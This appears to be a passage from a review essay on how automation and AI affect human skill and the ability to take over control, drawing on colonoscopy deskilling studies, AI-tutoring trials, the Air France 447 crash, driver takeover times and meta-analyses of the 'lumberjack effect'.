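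Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. A trial at these centres switched the software on or off by date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at all four centres, and the difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

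Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Doctors also found as many *advanced* adenomas per examination as before.

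Disuse is unlikely to explain the drop. The doctors still did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, and three months is a short time to forget a skill after an average of almost 28 years in practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. If so, the doctors had changed their habits and might have been able to change them back. Three of the researchers later called the study hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others.

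Later studies have not reproduced the fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors for three years at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. Across 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who started with high rates. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software and that the study included no beginners.

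Henry and East (2026) raised a different concern about the same data in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. Doctors had found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI but only 0.7% of those with it, which might mean that the software draws attention to trivial growths. The Japanese team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that these percentages represented only 31 and 16 cancers, and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause. This dispute is about how well doctors work while the software is on, so it does not settle whether they lose skill.

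*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. In this Norwegian study, 13 doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
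|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed reliably better or worse without the AI than it had at the start, so the doctors had apparently neither lost skill nor learned from the software.

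Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect fades when AI is taken away. That would reconcile the two results, but other explanations are possible. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the software, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error for this group is also consistent with a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

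In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls the Polish result a "signal", meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. This label seems right. Using AI may temporarily lower a doctor's unaided performance, but none of these studies establishes a lasting loss of skill.

### Skills that never form

The pilots and most of the endoscopists had learned their work before they began using automation. The evidence is stronger for people who learn with AI from the start, because researchers can randomly assign learners to conditions.

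One of the largest such trials, by Bastani and colleagues in 2025, involved about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, counts it among the strongest evidence available. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. They did 127% better on the practice problems and not detectably worse on the exam. Since the model was the same, the difference probably came from how much work the tutor left to the students.

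A smaller trial by Shen and Tamkin in 2026 is more relevant to supervision. They had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI help and some without. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and did not finish the task significantly faster. Their weaknesses included reading and debugging code, skills people need to check a coding agent's work. The developers who delegated the most to the AI had the lowest scores, but they chose how to use it, so they may have been less interested in learning to begin with.

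Help from AI does not always weaken people's skills. Fan also describes a 2026 trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Those who had used an AI assistant did better without it afterwards, and they kept most of the gain a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

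Shorter experiments may measure effort more than knowledge. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people 11 fraction problems, with or without GPT-5, and then three more that everyone had to solve alone. In the better controlled of their two fraction experiments, which analyzed 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the other group solved 77%. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, although both had scored about the same on a test at the start. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for people to forget fractions but may be long enough for them to become less willing to work them out. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also cautions that the trials by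 Bastani, Liu, and Shen and Tamkin do not by themselves show lasting skill loss.

Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, name the general problem that joint work by a person and an AI can improve while what the person can do alone stays the same or gets worse. The paper is conceptual, with no new experiment, and is mainly useful for separating outcomes often lumped together as "deskilling". A person may do better work with AI but learn nothing from it, may learn less than another method would have taught them, or may lose an ability they once had. Bastani's students learned less than their classmates, which is different from losing a skill. An employer who sees only the joint output cannot tell these outcomes apart. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people's scores while using AI systematically overestimated how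 well they did without it afterwards.

Trifonov and Levit also extend Bainbridge's warning about later generations to office work. Handing any one task to an AI may be sensible, but handing over many could leave too few people who can supervise the AI, recover from its failures and teach their successors. This is still a hypothesis. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, found that "capability erosion" made up 21.3% of more than 8,000 risk scenarios for AI agents at work. A language model wrote nearly all of those scenarios, so the figure shows that the risk is easy to imagine but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

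### Whether practice can replace experience

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This helps only if the manual period exercises the skill that is fading. Eleven of the 16 pilots in Casner's study sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice but left the flight director on, so they still had computer guidance on how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues doubted that this kind of practice keeps a pilot's instrument scanning sharp, and it does nothing for navigation skills if the flight management computer still sets the route.

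Manual practice on real work can also harm other people. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the benefit in ordinary clinics is close to that large, a doctor who practises without AI will miss growths that the software would have marked. Observational studies have often found no such benefit, and if they are right, practising without AI does patients little harm.

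Another option is to rotate people between automated and manual work. Doctors at the Polish and Japanese centres did this in effect, moving between examinations with and without AI. Unaided detection held up for three years in Japan but fell within months in Poland, so regular unaided work may not be enough if people put less effort into it. Neither study tested rotation directly by comparing it with continuous use of AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it, which would at least let a hospital notice a decline.

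Simulators avoid the risk to patients and passengers, and they can present more emergencies in an afternoon than a trainee would meet in a career. Bainbridge thought the type of simulator should depend on the skill. A very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but people can learn fast and accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Still pictures of a control panel can teach operators to detect some faults, but not those they recognise by how the readings change over time.

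Operators can't rehearse an unknown fault in a simulator, because somebody has to think of a fault before they can program it. Even when engineers foresee a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave if it has never happened. Practising known faults may not help much with unknown ones. Seven of Casner's pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the three failures no better than the other pilots. The group is small, but Casner and colleagues plausibly suggest that such training may cover a few familiar failures without teaching pilots how to approach an unfamiliar one.

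Bainbridge therefore wanted training to concentrate on general strategies. A trainer can present a known fault that is new to the trainee, who then has to reason from what they know about the plant. Written procedures are no substitute, because they cannot cover every possibility and the operator has to notice when they don't fit. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system "to provide intelligence".

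Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. In the invented plant, four faults a year kept each crew in practice at no extra cost. With one fault every ten years, the company has to pay for simulators and staff time to provide nearly all of that practice. Cutting the training budget because the controller has improved makes sense only if the company no longer expects the crew to take over.

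### Skills that people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills to machines without coming to harm. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the Polish doctors may have been reallocating their skill. A doctor who trusts the software to spot growths can concentrate on exposing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the abilities that staff need if the AI is missing, impaired or misleading. The Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at these other tasks, so it cannot confirm any reallocation.

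Their condition is reasonable but hard to meet. People can safely lose a skill if they won't need it when the machine fails, for example because the process can shut itself down or an independent backup can take over. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying. People without the skill must also be able to tell that the machine has failed. A calculator's flat battery is obvious to anyone, but noticing that a program has recommended a slightly wrong dose takes medical knowledge.

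Some skills also support others that people still need. Trifonov and Levit argue that people can often delegate transcription, translation and routine calculation without harm, but that doing causal diagnosis themselves develops abilities they will need later. The harm also depends on the person, since an expert may lose nothing by delegating a routine task that would have taught a beginner how the system behaves.

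Casner's pilots show how hard it can be to decide which skills to let fade. Nearly all of them remembered how to tune a radio beacon, a skill an airline might reasonably let its pilots forget if its aircraft had enough other ways to find their position. But they had trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what should happen next. Pilots need that ability even with the computer on, so that they notice when it is flying the wrong route.

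## Why taking over control in an emergency is hard

Even an alert and well-practised supervisor has to catch up with events before taking control. In a chemical plant, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, work out what state the process is in, choose an action and carry it out while the fault continues to develop. Someone who has been running the plant by hand has already done part of this work. People who have been watching a process instead of controlling it are worse at detecting problems and taking over, which is known as the *out-of-the-loop problem*. According to *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on complacency, David Kaber and Mica Endsley associated the problem in 1997 with lapses of vigilance, too much trust in the computer, decayed manual skill and lost situation awareness. Lost situation awareness alone can make a takeover fail, because rebuilding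 it takes time.

### Noticing a fault that the automation has hidden

A slow breakdown may be harder to identify than a sudden one, because the automatic controller's corrections can "camouflage" it, in Bainbridge's word. If a cooling pipe is gradually clogging, the only sign may be a coolant valve that opens a little further every hour. An operator working the valve by hand would probably soon wonder why the process needed so much coolant.

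Something similar happened to a China Airlines 747 near San Francisco in February 1985 (Gawron 2019, *Automation in Aviation*). One engine lost power while the autopilot was flying, and the autopilot compensated until it reached the limits of its control. When the captain disengaged it, the aircraft went into a high-speed dive, from which the crew recovered. Ten years later, a Tarom A310 took off from Bucharest in heavy snow with its automatic throttles engaged. One throttle jammed at take-off thrust while the other slowly moved back to idle. The growing imbalance rolled the aircraft further left, but the crew made only small corrections until seconds before it hit the ground.

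Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor the process for unusual movements, which in the plant would mean an alarm on the valve as well as on the temperature. She argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than get worse gradually under strain, as people can, because a gradual decline is hard to spot. But a controller that shuts off at the first sign of trouble will hand over control more often, sometimes for no good reason. An alarm on the valve avoids these extra handovers but adds to the number of alarms, and she warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights confuses people.

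### Rebuilding a picture of the process

Once the alarm sounds, the operator has to understand what the process is doing. Bainbridge used the term *working storage* for the knowledge of the current situation that operators keep in their heads while actively controlling a process. It consists of the predictions and decisions they have already worked out from the raw readings and expect to need, including what to do next. Someone heating a reactor by hand may know that the temperature will overshoot in ten minutes unless they reduce the steam, and that one of the pumps has been slow to respond all morning. A colleague who suddenly takes over sees the same temperature on the display but knows none of this.

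Working storage takes time to build, which is why the operators of manual plants came in before their shift. A supervisor who has to act at once may know a lot about the plant in general, but cannot apply that knowledge without time to check the plant's present state and think.

Bainbridge cited research showing that people also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. The failure may also disable the computer-generated displays that operators normally rely on. She therefore relayed a suggestion to show the most important readings on directly wired instruments and use the computer only for finer detail.

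### Choosing an action and carrying it out

How much a person can do in an emergency depends on how fast the failure develops. Bainbridge thought a manual shutdown was workable if the process could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. But a failure in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor may develop within seconds and without warning, and even an operator who had been in full control would have no useful working storage. She argued that nobody should build the process if engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response to such failures and the consequences are unacceptable.

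For failures in between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. If a person can't complete all the necessary actions in time, the machine has to perform some of them. This approach works only for kinds of failure that somebody foresaw, and the operator still has to recognise which kind it is.

The person taking over may also have to contend with automation that is still running. In 1991, an Interflug A310 was abandoning a landing at Moscow on autopilot when the pilots pushed the nose down. The autopilot adjusted the tail to bring the nose up, and the aircraft pitched violently up and down several times before the crew regained control. In 1994, the crew of a China Airlines A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. They then engaged the autopilot, and as they pushed the nose down to continue the approach,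 it adjusted the tail to bring the nose up. The aircraft stalled and crashed. To take over successfully, the pilots needed to know what both the aircraft and the autopilot were doing.

### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, wrote that as a system gains autonomy and becomes more reliable and robust, its operators' situation awareness falls and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. She called this the *automation conundrum*.

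Endsley's *human-autonomy system oversight model* combines decades of research on why people struggle to take over control and what designers can change. Successful oversight depends on situation awareness, which depends on where people direct their attention and how engaged they are in the task. Trust affects attention, since people look less often at a machine they trust. Engagement falls when people only receive information and no longer use it to make decisions. Endsley (2018) noted in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* that designers can also remove useful feedback, deliberately or by accident. For instance, a pilot whose autopilot moves the controls may no longer feel how much force the aircraft needs.

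These causes can reinforce each other. Endsley argues that to judge whether to trust a machine at a given moment, a person must know whether it is working, whether it is receiving good data and whether it was built for the situation. People who have stopped monitoring a machine because they trust it will therefore find it hard to tell when that trust is no longer justified.

In the model, designers can intervene in two main ways. They can design the interface to clearly show the machine's current mode and limits, explain what the machine is doing and why, indicate what it will do next, and prepare people for a handover. They can also change how the work is shared by choosing how much the machine does, whether that amount changes over time, and whether people control the machine through detailed commands or by setting goals.

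The conundrum concerns what happens when a person has to take over, so it does not imply that better automation causes more accidents overall. For example, a machine might fail 100 times a year, with operators mishandling 10% of the failures. If an improved version fails only ten times but operators mishandle half of those, bad outcomes fall from ten to five a year, even though each failure is five times as likely to end badly. The conundrum implies that operators will handle failures worse as automation improves, but not how much worse, so a designer cannot use it to predict whether total bad outcomes will rise or fall.

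Endsley used self-driving cars to show how long the awkward period might last. Google's Waymo test cars went 1,244 miles between disengagements (moments when the automation stopped driving) in 2015 and 5,596 miles in 2017, whereas human drivers in the United States went about 490,000 miles between crashes. The two measures are not directly comparable, because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and the Waymo figures are now old. But they illustrate how drivers can be needed too rarely to stay attentive but too often to be removed, which is one argument for skipping partial automation.

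### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. It crashed into the Atlantic less than four hours later. Search teams recovered its flight recorders from the seabed almost two years later, and France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. The times below are in Coordinated Universal Time.

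At about 2:02 the captain left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots continued the flight. At 2:08 they turned slightly left, probably to avoid bad weather. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot who was flying said "I have the controls".

The aircraft rolled to the right. The copilot at the controls corrected with large sideways movements of the stick and pulled the nose up sharply, which set off two brief stall warnings. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. At 2:10:16 the other copilot said that they had lost the speed readings. The aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute and losing speed. The other copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times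 to descend. His colleague lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the speed on the left-hand display was correct again, after 29 seconds of false readings.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. When the captain returned at about 2:11:42, the aircraft was descending through 35,000 feet at about 10,000 feet a minute. Neither copilot had mentioned the stall warning, and nobody identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

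This accident is a standard example of the out-of-the-loop problem, but the copilots had still been paying some attention to the flight, discussing the turbulence, their altitude and their route. The autopilot also failed obviously, as Bainbridge had wanted, with a light and a loud alarm. However, they did not understand why it had disconnected or how the aircraft was flying. The automatic thrust had just been slowing the aircraft a little, so when they took over, the engines were running at 84% when level flight required 95%. The second copilot did not notice the climb at first, and he could not easily see what his colleague was doing with the stick.

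The displays made it harder to recover that understanding. The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but they displayed no message about this to the crew. The screen instead listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could have led the crew to think the danger was flying too fast. Guidance bars on the main displays disappeared and reappeared, and at times they probably indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The stall warning had no visual counterpart, and for 34 of the 46 seconds before it became continuous, another alert had been filling the cockpit with noise.

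Later the stall warning became misleading. Whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could make the readings valid again and restart the warning. At least twice, the pilot responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped. Conflicting warnings also preceded a 1996 crash, in which the crew of a Birgenair 757 lost control after receiving overspeed and stall warnings close together, possibly because of a blocked airspeed probe.

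Weak manual skill was a separate problem. The BEA called the nose-up movements abrupt and excessive for high altitude, where an aircraft cruises close to its limits. Neither copilot had trained at high altitude in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. They had practised stalls at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. They lacked skill at high altitude because they had never been trained to acquire it, not because it had faded through disuse.

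The investigators did not rank these factors, but earlier incidents help to weigh them. Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to carry out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all who heard a stall warning thought it irrelevant, yet their aircraft stayed close to their intended paths. Since those crews had also been confused, the prolonged nose-up inputs seem to have set Air France 447 apart. The BEA could not establish why the pilot made them. Its possible explanations include shock, a fear of flying too fast and the guidance bars, so confusion may have partly caused the poor handling.

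### How long drivers need

Drivers of conditionally automated cars face a milder version of this problem. They can do something else until the system asks them to take over, whereas drivers of partly automated cars must watch the road. Honda introduced the first conditionally automated car in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its version in Germany in 2022. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adopted the law commissions' 2022 proposal to make the person in the driving seat a "user-in-charge", who does not have to monitor the road but must respond to a takeover request. The first type of system approved under this approach keeps a car in its lane on motorways and gives the user ten seconds to take over, according to the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025).

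Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what counts as taking over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers use two definitions. Some measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others measure the time until the first deliberate steering or braking. The review adopted the second definition because putting one's hands on the wheel is largely a reflex, and the time it takes hardly varies with the situation.

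The most commonly quoted takeover time is an average of 2.72 seconds, from an analysis of 520 results. But the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and within studies a minority of drivers typically took much longer than the rest. A system designed for the average driver would not give these drivers enough time. In a study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent (Claims Journal, *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles*, 2017).

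Drivers who have less time to take over generally react faster but drive worse afterwards. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers took over in 2.1 seconds on average when they had five seconds before the hazard, and in 2.9 seconds when they had seven. Takeover time therefore partly measures how rushed drivers feel, and a short time is weak evidence that they were ready.

*Automated driving, Requirements for drivers*, from the German insurers' accident researchers (UDV), describes a simulator study that timed 60 people at each stage of taking back control. After a highly distracting drive, 90% of the drivers had looked at the road within three to four seconds of the request to take over. They had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after six to seven seconds, and had switched off the automation after seven to eight. But they took 12 to 15 seconds to glance at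 the mirror and the speedometer. Most could therefore have met a ten-second limit without knowing what was behind them or how fast they were going. Those glances came at least five seconds after the drivers had their hands on the wheel, and in five seconds a car at 68 miles an hour travels about 150 metres.

The British study tested 97 people in two simulators, with activities such as reading a magazine, playing Tetris and pretending to eat popcorn. Some exceeded the ten-second limit for taking over, although nobody had told them about it. Even putting the lid back on a pen could cause a delay. People using a phone often took over quickly but kept using it as they started to drive. Drivers rarely checked their mirrors and looked mostly at the road and the speedometer. The automated drives lasted only two to four minutes, so the study could not show what happens after an hour of not driving.

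Giving drivers much more time has drawbacks too, because they may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and then add a margin. In ten studies that recommended a time limit, the average driver took 2.65 seconds and the recommended margin averaged another six, so most of the time would go to the part of the takeover after the driver first touches the controls. The approach depends on predicting the needs of a particular driver at a particular moment, and the sensors that might reveal what a driver is thinking are still the least proven. It also requires the car to detect its own limits early enough, which Air France 447's automation could not have done.

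### What accident records leave out

Experiments measure how people take over when researchers arrange a failure. Reports from real flights can show which problems occur in practice, but it is harder to tell from them how often these problems occur. The most detailed breakdown in Gawron's review of aviation accidents comes from a 1995 study by Funk, Lyall and Riley, who collected complaints about cockpit automation from research papers, accident and incident reports, and a survey of experts.

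| Problem | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| Poorly designed displays | 13% |
| Pilots focus too much attention on the automation | 8% |
| Pilots place too much confidence in the automation | 7% |
| Pilots may not need or maintain manual skills | 4% |
| Failures are hard for pilots to assess | 3% |
| Pilots are out of the control loop | 2% |
| Pilots have difficulty assuming control | 1% |

These figures are shares of the times a source mentioned a problem, not shares of accidents, so the low figure for assuming control does not mean that takeovers usually go well. The categories overlap, and Air France 447 would fit several.

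Incident reports may understate how often people lose awareness of a situation. Gawron recounts an analysis of 143 reports that pilots and others submitted to a confidential US database between 1986 and 1992. The most common failure of situation awareness was not monitoring something, usually because another task had distracted the person. In another analysis, by the US Federal Aviation Administration, only 6% of reports involved pilots who did not know which mode the automation was in. The agency's team suspected that the true figure was higher, since people find it difficult to report something they were not aware of.

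More recent figures link accidents to the moment of handover. Insurance Journal (2018) cites a 2013 report by the same agency on 26 accidents over a decade. In more than 60% of them, pilots made errors after an abrupt change in the automation. Because this percentage is drawn only from accidents, it does not show what share of such changes end in an accident, which a designer needs to know.

Crews who take over and continue safely seldom appear in these lists. The 747 near San Francisco and the A310 at Moscow are included because their recoveries were so dramatic. The crews who lost their airspeed readings before Air France 447 attracted much less attention, and the BEA found that imprecise reporting by crews often left investigators without testimony or cockpit recordings. Because those flights ended safely, the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators assumed that the existing procedure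 controlled the risk, and did not notice that crews were failing to use it.

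## Better routine performance against worse failures: what experiments show

To test how automation affects people's ability to cope with failures, experimenters give similar people the same task with different degrees of automation, let them get used to it, and then make the automation fail. Accident investigators lack this comparison, so they cannot tell whether the crew of Air France 447 would have coped better in a less automated aircraft.

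Many of these experiments bear on the *lumberjack effect*, which Christopher Wickens and his colleagues named after the idea that taller trees fall harder. The claim is that as the degree of automation rises, people and machine together should do better in normal operation, and the people should have less work. But the people should also have poorer situation awareness and do worse when the automation fails and they have to perform the task themselves. Unlike Endsley's automation conundrum, which concerns machines that become more reliable, the lumberjack effect concerns how much of the task a machine does, so researchers can test it with machines that fail equally often.

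### Students in charge of a space capsule

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. The system ran by itself until a fault, such as a leaking valve, set off an alarm. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair.

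One group of 14 students did all this unaided. The other three groups had a program that diagnosed the fault. For one group it did only that, for another it also listed the necessary actions, and for the last it carried out those actions once the student confirmed the diagnosis. Everyone worked by hand in the first of five 40-minute blocks and again in the last, after the researchers removed the programs.

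While the programs were working, the students with the most automation ordered the correct repair after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with just over 28 seconds in the other two assisted groups. They also kept the oxygen level in range better, and their workload ratings fell the most. Back under manual control, the two groups with less automation managed the oxygen considerably better than in the first block, presumably because they had practised. The group with the most automation did slightly worse than in its first block. This fits the lumberjack effect, but Manzey and colleagues called the evidence "weak", and they found no reliable difference in how often or how quickly the groups identified faults.

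The program had also given a wrong diagnosis near the end of the fourth block. In each assisted group, between 36% and 50% of students accepted it, while 13 of the 14 unaided students found the real cause. Most of those who accepted it had looked at all the readings needed to see that it was wrong. The group with the most automation had the lowest share of errors, though the differences between the assisted groups could easily be chance. More automation seemed to make it harder to manage without the program, but it did not make students more likely to follow the program when it was wrong.

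### Pooling 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined this experiment with 17 others from fields such as aviation and process control. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers compared rankings instead of averaging the effects.

Within each experiment, they ranked manual work 0 and the automated versions from 1 upwards. A version ranked higher if the machine did more within a stage or took over a later stage. They then ranked the results the same way, giving two versions the same rank if the difference between their results was not statistically significant.

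Bradshaw and colleagues' doubts about ranking automation matter less here, because in every comparison one version was at least as automated as the other in all respects. Real systems can be harder to rank. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had defined fixed levels of cockpit automation for their pilots. Several airlines dropped the levels after finding that pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking.

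Onnasch and colleagues measured the agreement between the two rankings with *Kendall's tau*. To calculate it, one takes every possible pair of versions and counts the pairs in which the more automated version had the higher result (*C*) and those in which it had the lower result (*D*). If *N* is the total number of pairs and *T* the number with tied results, then

τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*N* × (*N* − *T*))

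Tau is 1 if results always rise with automation, −1 if they always fall, and 0 if the rises and falls balance out.

Tau measures how consistently the results rise or fall, but not by how much. In the space-capsule experiment, three groups returned from automated to manual work, which makes three pairs. The two groups with less automation count as tied, and both did better than the group with the most. So *C* is 0, *D* is 2, *N* is 3 and *T* is 1, and tau is −2 / √6, or −0.816. This value, which the meta-analysis gives, looks like a strong effect even though the original paper described a weak one. In an experiment with only two versions, any significant difference, however small, gives a tau of 1 or −1.

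The averages across experiments were as follows. The last three columns count the experiments that pointed in each direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As predicted | No clear link | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Performance after return to manual control | 9 | −0.337 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.242 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
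| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

More automation clearly helped while it worked. The drawbacks are less certain, because only half of the experiments measured a return to manual control, and only five of those nine found the predicted decline. In tests that looked only for an effect in the predicted direction, the average effect on workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and the average effect on situation awareness only just reached it. Onnasch and colleagues considered the lumberjack effect largely confirmed, but warned that the evidence on situation awareness was limited. Their conclusion seems fair for routine performance and somewhat generous for the rest.

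Onnasch and colleagues also suggested that the drawbacks become serious when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the average tau for the return to manual control was −0.90, compared with −0.337 overall. They reasoned that people who choose their own actions keep better track of the situation. They advised that, where a takeover could matter, designers should leave operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

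That advice may be right, but the −0.90 only weakly supports it. Only two of the six experiments measured a return to manual control, and the same three researchers ran both. One was the space-capsule experiment, where students who received recommended actions recovered about as well as those who received only a diagnosis. The decline appeared in the group whose program also carried out the actions, which is one step beyond the proposed boundary.

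Some earlier researchers had hoped that a medium degree of automation would give most of the benefit without making people perform worse when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree below which adding automation avoided this harm. But they had few experiments and only rankings to work with, so they could not tell whether the harm grows steadily or jumps at some point, which a designer would need to know.

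### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that the results might help people design simple tasks, but objected to applying them to complex work. Only one of the four experiments with other participants measured a return to manual control. It involved air traffic controllers and contributed a tau of zero.

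*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the effect of increasing automation on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's entire control room. Eight crews worked through operating procedures under four conditions. In one they followed the procedures by hand, and in the other three a computer system took over progressively more of the work.

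Each scenario began with a routine test of the valves that relieve pressure in the reactor, during which one valve stuck open. The crew could stop the loss of coolant by closing a second valve, called a block valve, in the same line. Later, a fault elsewhere in the plant and then an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the relief valves into use again. Each time, the crew had to deal with the stuck valve along with the other problems.

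With more automation, the crews did not handle the failure measurably worse, and their workload did not fall. Their situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the effect "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### Whether this was a fair test

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; "DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure. The valve had broken, but the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures still worked. A working system that does more might well give a crew more help in managing a fault. In their view, a proper test would have had the system shut down or recommend a wrong step.

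They also pointed out that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance, so the experiment could not have revealed a trade-off between routine work and failures. With only eight crews, it might also have missed a real decline.

Another objection was to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues thought the questionnaire partly measured general knowledge of the plant. They gave more weight to the operators' own reports of feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, which did fit the lumberjack effect.

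Jamieson and Skraaning answered the complaint about sample size well. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and still found no reliable effect on response times or task performance. They calculated that this larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. Their explanation of the operators' reports was less persuasive. They thought the reports might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation. Both are possible, but neither explains why operators also understood the situation better with more automation.

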